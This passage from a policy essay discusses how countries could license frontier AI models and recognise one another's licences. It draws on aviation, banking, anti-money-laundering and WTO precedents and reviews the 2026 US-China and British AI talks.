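2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In the version the authors sketch, it licenses large models, the firms that train them, and big data centres, which must refuse to serve unlicensed firms.
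3. The organisation checks whether the country has passed the laws and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After some time, the organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

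The last step is meant to overcome countries' common reluctance to be the one that punishes a violator of an international agreement. If every certified country must restrict trade with a violator, sparing an ally requires changing the rules. The authors concede that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

National regulators would inspect their own countries' developers, so the organisation would see fewer trade secrets. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their firms. The proposal's example of a threshold for licensing a model is 10^24 operations. By rough estimates, that would cover V4-Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, though probably none of them would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

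The model for much of this is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body that sets standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It checks whether countries have the required rules and uses 11 outcomes to assess whether those rules work in practice. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They add that it is hard to tell how much this reduced money laundering, so the figures are better evidence that such pressure changes laws than that it changes criminals' behavior.

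The import ban would be very hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. DHS is having similar trouble with software "developed using" DeepSeek. A workable ban would cover only the models themselves and products that run them.

The promise of more chips may also be a weaker incentive for China than it was in 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

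Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions would probably survive a WTO challenge if they followed internationally agreed standards and were effective. A dispute over shrimp suggests that they would also need to allow for foreign rules that differ but work about as well. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and turned away turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 it won.

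An AI law should therefore accept a Chinese regulatory system that worked differently but achieved the same safety. It should also let a careful developer in an uncertified country apply with its own evidence. Standards written only by a group of allies would carry less legal weight, since WTO rules on technical standards for goods favour bodies that all members can join.

### How aviation and bank regulators rely on one another

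Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept one another's aircraft certificates and crew licences if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Chinese law, for instance, recognises foreign certificates on that condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses other countries' regulators itself. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones until September 2023. A similar limit on growth would suit AI licensing, because hospitals could keep the models they already used while the foreign regulator fixed its problems.

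Other regulators lost trust in the FAA after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and they had largely relied on its work. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. The European regulator then did its own review of the design and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA did. A government that recognizes another country's AI licenses should have the same freedom to suspend a model at once and to repeat the tests before letting it back.

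A regulator can repeat foreign AI tests only if it has kept the skills to do so. A country that relied entirely on foreign testers would have nobody to check their work if it stopped trusting them.

Banking is a closer parallel to a firm licence, because supervisors look at the whole company. The case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shaped the rules. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after discovering huge fraud. BCCI had split its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and operated in about 70 countries, and no supervisor saw the whole group. A year later the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors set common standards, said that each international bank should have a capable home authority supervising it as a single group. If a bank had none, other countries could restrict it or keep it out.

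The US Congress passed a similar rule for foreign banks in 1991. Before a foreign bank may open an American branch, the Federal Reserve generally has to find that authorities in its home country supervise the entire bank. An AI licensing law could apply the same test and give a foreign developer a firm licence if its home authority oversaw training, security and internal use as well as products.

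No major AI power would clearly pass that test today. China's filing procedure covers services for the public and concentrates on political content. The United States has no frontier licensing authority, so European officials have no American licence to recognise. If the FRONTIER Act passed, they might start with reports from its independent verifiers.

Even when a company's home supervisor is capable, the country where its customers live may have to pay for the supervisor's mistakes. European rules let the Icelandic bank Landsbanki take savings from British customers through a branch that Iceland supervised. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, the British government reimbursed the savers and used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets. An authority that recognises foreign AI licences could therefore still require a bond from each developer.

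Under WTO rules on services, a country that recognises one member's licences must give other members a fair chance to show that theirs are as good. The United States could accept British inspections and reject Chinese ones, but it would have to base that decision on the quality of the inspections.

### The talks of 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

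In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the topic in the two governments' discussions most relevant to licensing. If American and Chinese testers used similar methods, each could at least understand the other's results. But sharing a method does not let anyone examine a particular model, and neither side has offered to accept the other's findings.

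The incident channel could help a licensing authority in an emergency, for example if thieves stole the weights of a Chinese model and Beijing warned Washington. But two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that gave the other side grounds to ban its developer's models.

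The clearest result of the Shenzhen summit was an agreement between Trump and Xi, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same summit.

Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

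Independent checks come closest to inspection. Their value to a licensing authority would depend on who chose the checkers, whether they could see training records, and whether other countries had to accept their findings. A strong text would be hard to get through the G20, which works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A smaller group, like the "coalition of the willing" in its headline, might agree on more, but it would probably leave out China, where DeepSeek trains its models.

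Britain has also put these talks ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This makes recognition harder to negotiate, because Britain would have no licence of its own to offer in exchange.

None of these efforts yet lets one country's officials inspect a developer in another, or obliges a government to accept a foreign licence or test. The closest example is the British and American testing institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which did not commit either government to rely on the other. The two countries could go further by agreeing on a few tests for dangerous abilities and accepting each other's results. That would spare developers some duplicate testing, but it would not show how a model was trained.
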